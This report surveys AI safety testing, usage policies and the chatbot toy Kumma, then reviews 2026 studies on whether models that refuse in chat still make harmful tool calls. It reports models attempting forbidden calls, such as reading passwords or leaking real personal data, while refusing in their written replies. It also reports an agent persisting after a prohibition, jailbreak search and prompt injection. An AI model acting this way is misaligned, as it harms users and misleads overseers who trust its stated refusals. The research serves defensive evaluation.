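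OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, shows the test settings more clearly. OpenAI ran its main tests on harmful requests and its jailbreak tests without filters or other system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. The results do not show how much harmful material would get through the complete ChatGPT product, where filters should stop some of it.

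For users under 18, OpenAI tested the model with its protections for teenagers switched on. Those scores apply to products in which OpenAI knows or estimates a user's age. They may not hold for a developer's app that can't pass a user's age to the model.

Reasoning level is another setting that can differ between tests. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning level available in its products, because that reflects most use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice makes sense on its own, but the reported safety scores and capabilities therefore come from the same model at different reasoning levels.

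Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also from November, describes two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A finding about the model's tendency to deceive should hold for both products, but how much it helps with a cyberattack depends on the product.

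Anthropic has relied on this reasoning before. It measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and said it expected Fable 5's to be similar because the model was the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 applies this reasoning to a different model, which it compares with Fable 5. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and that tests of Opus 5 had found no new alignment concerns. Those tests are essential to the argument because a less capable model can still behave worse.

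Test results can also depend on the product for reasons that have little to do with safeguards. For the 5.2 card, Anthropic gave teams of scientists difficult biology problems and access to Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's finding that the teams ran into serious practical problems, which Anthropic linked to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's abilities. If Anthropic is right, the exercise may have underestimated what the model could do with better tools.

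### An appendix for dots

OpenAI's dots are a useful test of how far results for a model carry over to a new product. A dot is an always-on agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work, often delegates to other agents, and follows up with the user by text message, email or Slack. When OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, it added an appendix about them to the GPT-6 Astra card published earlier that month.

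OpenAI repeated several alignment tests with time limits ranging from four minutes to a simulated year. One test measures how often the model persists with an action after a warning has prohibited it. The model persisted in 17.2% of runs with the four-minute limit and 15.0% with the one-year limit, so there was no sign that extra time made this behavior more common. OpenAI cautioned that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the unfamiliar one-year setting, so the lower rate might only mean that it did less.

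OpenAI also designed new tests for agents that move from one task to the next. In one, a dot did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. Its authorisation often changed without the user saying so directly, so the dot had to work out the limits from business records and other clues. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten.

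OpenAI noted that the same problem can arise in long Codex sessions, so it may not be specific to dots. But many safety tests end after one task, and a test like that would have missed it. The result is a good reason to test a product the way people will use it, even when the model is already familiar.

Other protections carried over. In OpenAI's comparison, its cybersecurity filters blocked 92% of requests for attack code and simulated attacks in both dots and Codex. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. The rate of severe misalignment in a set of difficult workplace tests was also similar, at 0.84% for dots and slightly higher for Codex. The misalignment comparison does not isolate the effect of the new product, because dots followed different rules about when to ask the user for confirmation.

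For dangerous capabilities, the appendix refers readers to the original tests. This matters little for cybersecurity, where Astra is already rated Critical. But its biological and chemical rating is only High, so a more capable product could in principle warrant a higher rating. The original tests may have taken long-running agents into account, but OpenAI reported no separate biological test of dots.

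### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Many agents have much less public documentation than dots. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that only four had their own system cards. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose agents that the public could use and that had a large audience or a major developer behind them. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and corrections from the companies, and ran no safety tests of their own.

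The gaps were concentrated in the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of these 240 fields (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. The share was highest for business agents, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight of its safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

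The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no disclosed internal safety results for 25. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without comparable information about safety.

The index cannot include tests that companies kept private or reports published after 2025, such as the dots appendix. The researchers recorded "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist, and "none found" when they could not. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments.

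Even the number of agent-specific cards is open to interpretation. In its case study of ChatGPT Agent, the same paper lists only that agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. This count leaves out OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, possibly because reports on coding tools often cover both a model and the agent built on it, which makes them harder to classify.

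## How usage policies reach developers, resellers and end users

Many products built on an AI model are made by companies other than the model's provider, and the provider may never have tested them. It controls these products mainly through its usage policy, which is passed on through a chain of contracts.

Suppose a start-up sells a homework app to schools and buys access to Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic has a contract with the cloud provider, which has a contract with the start-up. The pupil has at most accepted the start-up's terms. Anthropic applies its usage policy to all of them, including the pupil, who may never have heard of Anthropic. Someone who uses the Claude app agrees to the policy directly, because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include it.

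Since the end user often has no contract with the model company, the developer is responsible for what the user does. Under OpenAI's November 2023 *Business Terms*, a business customer was responsible for all activity under its account, including activity by its app's users. If someone sued OpenAI over the app, the customer generally had to cover the damages and legal costs. OpenAI could suspend the customer or a single end user for repeated or serious violations.

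The table shows the usual position of each party, though individual contracts differ.

| Party | What it has agreed to | What it can see | Whom it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Contracts with resellers and developers | Traffic from each account, often not who is typing | Resellers, developers and sometimes single end users |
| Cloud reseller | The model company's terms, which it passes on | Its customers' accounts | Its customers |
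| Downstream developer | The usage policy, and responsibility for its users | Its own product and users | Its users |
| End user | The product's terms | The product's replies | Nobody, but can report a problem |

The model company has the most power to stop a harmful product but often knows little about the people using it. The developer, which knows much more about them, has a commercial reason not to report itself.

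A reseller's copy of a usage policy can also go out of date. Databricks, a data platform that offers OpenAI's models to its own customers, hosts a copy of OpenAI's October 2025 policy in its documentation. The copy is a printout dated 7 November 2025, so it lacks the rules OpenAI added a year later. The newer version may still bind Databricks' customers through their contracts, but a developer who read only the copy would not know about the added rules.

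### OpenAI's rules since 2021

OpenAI used to check applications before they reached the public. According to the changelog in its policy, OpenAI made clear in early 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, and a few weeks later, in March, it added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November 2021 its guidelines distinguished uses it would almost always approve from uses it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganised the rules under the name "App Review".

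OpenAI then ended this system in two steps about two weeks apart. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an app, as long as they followed the policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register their apps and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. It launched ChatGPT later that month.

In a review before launch, the reviewer can ask who the product is for, whereas monitoring usually starts from the text passing through the API and can catch a violation only after it happens. But the reviewer may see only a description of the product, the developer can change the product after the review, and every developer has to wait.

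Later revisions mostly changed how OpenAI organised its rules. It merged its policies on use cases and content in February 2023, added guidance for specific services in January 2024, and adopted one universal policy in October 2025. However, the universal policy does not replace all product-specific rules. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists several separate sets of terms, including those for advertising tools, financial services and a wallet feature in ChatGPT.

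OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as housing and medicine without human review. The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 instead prohibits automating "high-stakes actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions and submissions. The change matters for agents because filing someone's housing application, for example, is a submission even if the agent has arguably not decided anything.

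OpenAI also narrowed its rule on professional advice. In 2025 it prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. It now prohibits building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others without that involvement. The change puts the duty on the developer of a legal advice app and makes it clearer that a person asking about their own lease is not breaking the rule.

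The new version also requires more types of customers to get OpenAI's approval in advance. The 2025 policy already required it for national security and intelligence uses, and the new one adds law enforcement and "model-access intermediaries", the platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An intermediary can put many developers behind one account, which makes it harder for OpenAI to identify the one misusing a model or to suspend that developer alone. Anthropic deals with a similar problem by banning unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

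OpenAI has not brought back general app review, so a toymaker needs no approval merely to give a toy a voice.

### Anthropic's rules for agents, machines and high-risk advice

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, such as having an agent track people's online activities without notice or consent.

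The clause settles who is accountable when an agent breaks the rules but does not help the user control the agent. A business that builds its own agent can restrict its tools and keep logs. Someone who switches on a ready-made browser agent has far fewer options and may not notice when a malicious web page redirects the agent.

The policy's rules for physical machines apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. Anthropic's examples include steering a vehicle where people may be present, operating a press, releasing hazardous chemicals and adjusting a drug dose. The operator must have a qualified person who can stop the machine. The operator must also ensure that the machine stops or holds a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, since a lost connection could leave a moving robot arm, for example, with no instructions.

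These rules exclude equipment that Claude only monitors, and commands that a qualified person reviews before the machine carries them out. They also exclude household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits, if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. That probably exempts most smart thermostats, although a heating failure could be dangerous for a frail person living alone.

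Anthropic has changed the scope of its rules on high-risk advice twice since introducing them in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024). The policy that followed in June 2024 required a qualified professional to review legal, medical, financial and several other kinds of advice or decisions if they went to the public or concerned an individual. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the requirements applied only when the model's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. The November 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation in any of 11 listed areas.

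Under the 2025 wording, for example, a company that sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants could argue that the rules did not apply, because the ranking went from one business to another and the applicant never saw it. The 2026 policy explicitly lists the ranking of candidates. A qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must now review it before anyone acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI played a part.

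The exclusions are still broad, exempting general information, wellness content, the application of a fixed rule, and internal research or summarisation that is not the final recommendation. If a recruiter asks Claude to summarise 300 applications and then picks ten people to interview, the summaries arguably fall under the last exemption. Yet an applicant whose best qualification is missing from the summary may have no better chance of an interview than one whom Claude ranked last.

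The exemption for favourable decisions is easier to defend. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim without human review where the law allows, because the customer gets what they asked for, but a partial payment does not count as favourable.

The rules fit least well when someone asks Claude directly about their own test results. They require the user to arrange a review, but here the user is the patient, and there is no business in between that could employ a doctor.

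### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow some government customers to work under different rules. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's policy has let the company tailor its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately limit harm. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. The published policies do not list these arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell from them which rules apply to a particular agency.

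On 27 February 2026, the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The designation could make federal contracting officers more reluctant to buy products that use Claude.

The department wanted the two restrictions removed. The argument for removing them is that a government answerable to voters and courts, not a private supplier, should decide which lawful operations its armed forces carry out. Anthropic maintained that the restrictions had to stay, and its policy had never promised governments an exception on request. The argument for keeping them is that a company can decline to sell its product for uses it considers too dangerous, and that a restriction offers little protection if the most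 powerful customer can have it removed.

Nine months later, Anthropic's general policy still prohibited surveillance without consent and the development of weapons, and allowed tailored government contracts. OpenAI's November 2026 policy also bars approved security customers from using its tools for mass domestic surveillance and requires them to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. The two companies' published positions on surveillance are therefore fairly close. The dispute suggests that a company can maintain such limits only as long as it is willing to lose the customer.

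### The Kumma bear

One test of OpenAI's rules involved a teddy bear. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of toys with built-in chatbots. The group bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not keep an internet connection. The three were Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model; and Miko 3, a small robot.

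The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. For the rocket and the robot, they set the user's age to five in many of the tests. Kumma had no age setting. The toys sometimes answered the same question differently, so the results are examples of what the toys could produce, not failure rates.

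Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult. In short exchanges about mature topics, it tended to offer a little information and change the subject. In longer exchanges, it discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced sexual ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3 usually didn't retain one remark by the time of the next, which made it dull to talk to but also hard to steer past its limits. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask about sex the way they had, but they were surprised by how readily Kumma escalated.

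OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying FoloToy had violated policies that "apply to every developer using our API". FoloToy also temporarily stopped selling its AI toys.

A year later, PIRG tested seven toys, including Kumma. The bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy might have changed the model, its instructions or its filters, but the test results do not show which. Still, the toy seems to have improved after the bad publicity and a suspension.

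It did not lead to a similar improvement across the market. A plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers in PIRG's tests for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a rigorous review after the first. A panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, much as Kumma's had in 2025.

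### Why the rule did not prevent the harm

OpenAI's usage policy already covered FoloToy's bear. The October 2025 version, in force two weeks before PIRG published its report, prohibited exposing minors to sexual or violent content through any OpenAI service, and FoloToy was a developer using one.

But OpenAI no longer required anyone to review a toy before it went on sale. In March 2026, PIRG applied for developer access to several companies' models under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes.

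A sign-up question is weak protection because a careless toymaker can answer it falsely, but the model company can still use the answers to decide which accounts to watch. Monitoring is harder without that information because the same words can be acceptable in one product and forbidden in another. OpenAI, for example, does not prohibit all sexual conversation between its models and adults. Unless FoloToy told OpenAI that its users were children, OpenAI would have had to infer this from the conversation.

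Anthropic's policy avoids part of this difficulty by prohibiting sexually explicit content for everyone. A filter can enforce this ban without knowing the user's age, though adults lose a legitimate use. A similar ban would not work for Kumma's directions to the kitchen knives, because such directions are harmless when an adult asks for them.

Long conversations made the problem worse. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Kumma usually changed the subject early on, so a toymaker who tested the bear with a few quick questions might reasonably have concluded that it was safe enough, even though children can talk to a toy for much longer.

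Model companies may not know which products use their models. After PIRG reported on Alilo's bunny in December 2025, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. The Ars Technica report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* adds that OpenAI was investigating whether the toy used its API. Alilo might have bought access through an intermediary, used an account that OpenAI did not recognise or used a different model. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries could help in the first case, if the intermediary knows its own customers.

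It is also unclear whether a stricter written rule would have helped much. Google's API terms prohibit products for people under 18, but Gadget Review names two lines of toys that use Gemini anyway. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that no one under 13 may use any of its models, yet it pointed them to a policy that lets developers build for children if they keep the children safe. Anthropic bars minors from its own apps but has allowed other companies to build products for them since 2024, on condition that they add safety features and disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's policy is at least consistent, because it specifies who must provide the protection that the ordinary app lacks. All three companies still depend on toymakers to follow the rules.

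Toys can also harm children in ways that content rules don't cover. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the risk of three toys unacceptable in January, partly because their design encourages emotional attachment. One of them, Miko 3, had deflected most of PIRG's questions about sex and drugs, but it also told a PIRG researcher during testing that it would feel very sad if the researcher left. OpenAI's rules on minors mostly list kinds of content and dangerous activities, so a toy could follow them closely and still pressure a child to keep playing.

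Suspension can cut off the model in bears that families have already bought, whereas a shop can only stop selling new ones. But each model company can enforce its policy only on its own model, and Kumma's owners could choose between models from several companies through a web interface. The bear's most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so OpenAI's suspension would not have stopped them.

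Retailers control which toys they sell. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by late November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the products that PIRG flagged. More than 150 organisations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to remove children's chatbot toys altogether. They had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age range of 16 to 18.

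Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and said companies selling AI toys must get its approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. This resembles the app review that OpenAI ended in 2022, except that a retailer does the checking. A retailer can examine the finished toy, including its age setting and choice of models, but it cannot easily tell when the toymaker later changes the model over the internet. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay, who welcomed the removals but said Amazon had missed a few toys and it was unclear how the company would approve new ones.

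## When a model trained to refuse in chat is given tools

Usage policies need safeguards to enforce them. One safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, reaches every product that runs on the same weights. But companies developed much of this training for chatbots, and an agent can also send messages, move money and delete files. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuses it when it has the tools to carry it out.

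### How a model learns to refuse

A model usually learns to refuse harmful requests after its main training. Human raters, or another AI model following written principles, compare possible replies to such a request and prefer the refusal. The company then adjusts the model's weights to make similar refusals more likely. This training therefore mostly rewards the model for what it writes.

An agent can also produce tool calls, which are structured requests to run an action such as opening a file or sending a payment. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result, and the model may make several more calls before it writes its final reply. A refusal in that reply can therefore come after the action has already happened. For example, a hospital assistant could retrieve a patient's records and then say it can't share them, or an agent could send a payment and then refuse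 to make it.

There was still good reason to expect refusals to carry over, because the same network generates both replies and tool calls. A model that has learned to recognise a harmful request could use that knowledge for either. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) suggest that replies and tool calls may depend on partly separate internal processes, and that training on text mainly affects the one that produces replies. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiment measured only behaviour.

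Li and Zhao (2026) raise a different objection in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that refusal suits harmful content because the harm is in the text itself, where a model can learn to recognise it, but that whether an action is harmful often depends on who has authorised it. For example, an administrator may be allowed to delete a customer's record, while a temporary worker who types the same request may not be. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make actions safe and that software outside the model has to enforce the limits.

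### Refusing in words while making the call

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models from leading developers in simulated workplaces in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each workplace had four or five mock tools and some planted personal data. The models received seven harmful requests in each setting. Five of these used a known jailbreak technique and two were stated plainly. The researchers used a fixed set of rules, not an AI judge, to determine whether each tool call was forbidden.

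The researchers also varied the standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety version also told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. The third version encouraged the model to call tools proactively. The table shows how often each model responded to a harmful request without attempting a forbidden call.

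| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing only the wording of the instructions shifted the results by between 21 points (Claude) and 57 points (GPT-5.2). Developers who use the API usually write these instructions themselves. A developer who tells an agent to be proactive, hoping to make it more useful, could make it much less safe without changing the model.

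Even with the safety instructions, models attempted a forbidden call and then refused in their final reply in 219 runs, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 harmful runs with those instructions. All six models did this, and nearly half of the cases came from the legal setting. The share of each model's written refusals that came after an attempted forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. The worst result came from GPT-5.2 with the instructions that encouraged tool use. It refused in writing in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%).

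Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. A model might query a database, see that the results were sensitive and then withhold them, which the benchmark would count as a refusal contradicted by an action. The researchers reply that the query is itself a violation. That is clearly true of a payment but more debatable for a lookup whose results nobody sees. The mock tools also returned all their data without requiring a login, whereas a real hospital's server might have rejected the request.

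Claude's lead partly reflects how seldom it used tools. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of harmful runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, every model did badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Making no calls is a good response to a harmful request, so Claude's 80% is a good result, but it is weak evidence that Claude would choose its calls carefully in a product that relies on constant tool use. DeepSeek also improved by making fewer calls of every kind, oddly when the instructions encouraged tool use.

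The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes noticed the danger and acted anyway. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt and resolved not to help. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". That run did have access controls, which blocked the calls. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal details in its reply while putting the real values into its tool calls.

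Cartagena and Teixeira also ran every scenario with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. With neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and by up to 31 for GLM. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points.

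The lack of a deterrent effect was almost inevitable, however, because a model encountered the rules only when they blocked one of its calls, and by then the run already counted as a failure. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can limit leaks, but it doesn't test whether a model would behave better if it were told the rules from the start.

### The same request with and without tools

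The GAP benchmark compares a model's words and actions within a single run. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compare a model's behavior with and without tools, which is closer to what happens when a company adds tools to a chatbot. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, in groups of three. Each group contains the same request as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure to comply.

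Their main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool run is unsafe:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received 384 harmful requests both in chat and with tools. It refused 75.3% of them in chat, or about 289. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. Dividing by the number of chat refusals keeps a model from scoring well or badly just because it refuses more or less often than others.

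For comparison, the published rates can also be used to estimate how often each model made unsafe calls on the requests it had not refused in chat. Qwen made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. About 59 of these calls must therefore have come from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The last column of the table gives this rate for the other models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call after no chat refusal (calculated) |
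|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, a refusal in chat went with a lower chance of an unsafe call, so chat tests carry some information about actions. For Llama, the chance was about half as high after a refusal, but for Qwen it was only slightly lower. The two models refused at almost the same rate in chat, so someone choosing between them by their chat tests would not have seen this difference.

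Command-R's low figure needs the same caution as Claude's in the GAP results. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A more capable agent built on the same model might need to call tools far more often, and its safety results could then be quite different.

Added pressure raised the divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral. It made no difference for Llama and Command-R, and Gemma's divergence fell slightly. Most of the divergence therefore appeared without added pressure. Compared with neutral instructions, safety instructions reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

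The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts asked for particular ones, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The GAP benchmark reduces this concern somewhat, because it tested requests both with and without the names of the tools, and only GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference, of about 10 points.

### What changes when tools appear

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, studied the change from chatbot to agent one step at a time. They tested eight open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (learned weights) on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark. Refusal rates fell in every model between ordinary chat and the full agent setting, with drops ranging from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

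Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat. When the researchers added instructions written for an agent but gave it no tools, it refused 96%. They then showed it the tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose, and it refused 40%. When they told it to act instead, it refused 10%.

Across the eight models, just making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop. The instructions in that condition were somewhat contradictory, since one part still told the model to make tool calls. Without that part, the share was 23% to 62%. Adding tools to an existing chatbot could therefore weaken its refusals before anyone asks it to act. But at the same step, the researchers switched their scoring from an AI judge that read the replies to a program that looked for tool calls, which may have contributed to the drop.

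Both research groups also examined the models' internal activity for an explanation. Gupta and colleagues started from earlier work suggesting that a single direction in this activity largely controls refusal. They found the direction by taking the difference between the average activity for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. They could then measure how strongly any new request activated it.

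The signal was weaker with tools in all five models except Llama. A weak signal also helped predict unsafe calls. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the signal could be used to identify the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weakened signal causes unsafe calls or only predicts them, the researchers restored it to its level in chat. This prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no tool call at all instead of a safer one. The researchers also strengthened the signal further. At the highest setting that still produced coherent output, Qwen's unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but its use of tools for harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%.

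The signal may also be less specific than its name suggests. When the researchers removed it during ordinary chat, Qwen and Gemma refused more often, though they would have been expected to refuse less if the signal controlled refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the same kind of contrast between harmful and harmless requests and found that tools shifted it, but by no more than the shift along randomly chosen directions. A weaker signal might therefore be a side effect of a general change in the model's activity.

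Rodríguez and colleagues put more weight on how the models used their internal signal of harm. With tools available, their internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless requests well. But at the same measured level of harm, a model was much less likely to refuse with tools than in chat, especially when that level was low. With tools, the models seemed to detect the harm but need a stronger signal before refusing.

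Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. The test was an automated search for changes to the input that would overcome a refusal, using only requests the model had refused both with tools and in chat. Within 40 steps, the search succeeded on every request when Llama-3.1-70B had tools and on none in chat. The gap was much smaller for Ministral-3-8B, at 100% with tools and 92% in chat.

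None of this shows where in training the difference arises. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so a model that thinks before acting might behave differently, though Claude's reasoning about the passwords shows that thinking first does not always help.

### Evidence that text training can carry over

The experiments discussed so far tested finished models, so they could not show how training on text affects tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. They then trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary replies to harmless requests. The training examples contained no tool calls and did not overlap with the test requests.

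This training reduced how often three models called the tool on harmful requests, by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

This result is hard to reconcile with Li and Zhao's claim that training cannot make actions safe, or with the idea that words and actions depend on entirely separate processes. But after the extra training, the models still called the tool on many harmful requests: Mistral-Nemo on roughly 28% (down from 90%), Hermes on roughly 30% (down from 85%) and Llama on roughly 51% (down from 70%).

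The results for the other four models were inconclusive. One used the tool noticeably less often for harmless requests, two stopped using it for such requests, and the fourth began to repeat fragments of tool calls. The researchers ran the training only once per model, so another run might have produced different numbers. They describe the result as a pilot.

Fetching a web page is also a mild action compared with sending money. A call can even be appropriate for a harmful request, for example if the model needs to classify the page. Nawal and colleagues therefore judged the final answers as well. After a call, the answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. But counting calls alone can mislead. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from its own knowledge instead, and 67% of its answers overall were harmful.

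Before the extra training, the models wrote a refusal alongside about a third of their harmful tool calls. The finding from the GAP benchmark therefore also holds for smaller models given plain requests with no jailbreak. A safeguard that checked only the written reply would have marked those runs as safe.

### Results from newer models

Most of these experiments used open models that are much smaller than the best commercial ones. Nawal and colleagues tested three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests. The six models in the GAP benchmark were more capable, but their developers have since released newer ones.

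Older tests of complete browser agents found high rates of compliance. In March 2025, *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 250 harmful tasks on realistic copies of a forum, a shop and other websites. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the tasks, and attempted or completed 68.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted or completed 36.0%. The agents had to work through real web pages, so mock tools cannot fully explain the gap between refusals in chat and refusals with tools. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to current products.

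Anthropic's recent system cards test malicious requests to agents separately from harmful requests in chat. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models did, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful chat messages somewhat more often. Safeguards in chat and in agentic use can therefore change by different amounts from one model to the next, even at a company that tests both.

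The system card for Claude Opus 5 also supports the finding that standing instructions matter. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat app improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API, which it tested without them.

Similar overall refusal rates in chat and in agents would not show that refusals carry over, because a model could refuse 90% of harmful requests in each setting but comply with different ones. Gupta and colleagues' method would detect this because it compares the model's responses to each request across the two settings. Repeating it with a current commercial model would require API access and a set of matched prompts, but need not be expensive, since the whole GAP experiment cost about $120.

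### Prompt injection

In the experiments above, the harmful request came from the user. In a prompt injection attack, harmful instructions come from something the agent reads while carrying out an innocent request. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails might contain text intended to make the agent forward the user's bank statements. OpenAI describes the aim as making the agent follow the attacker's intent instead of the user's, and calls prompt injection an open challenge.

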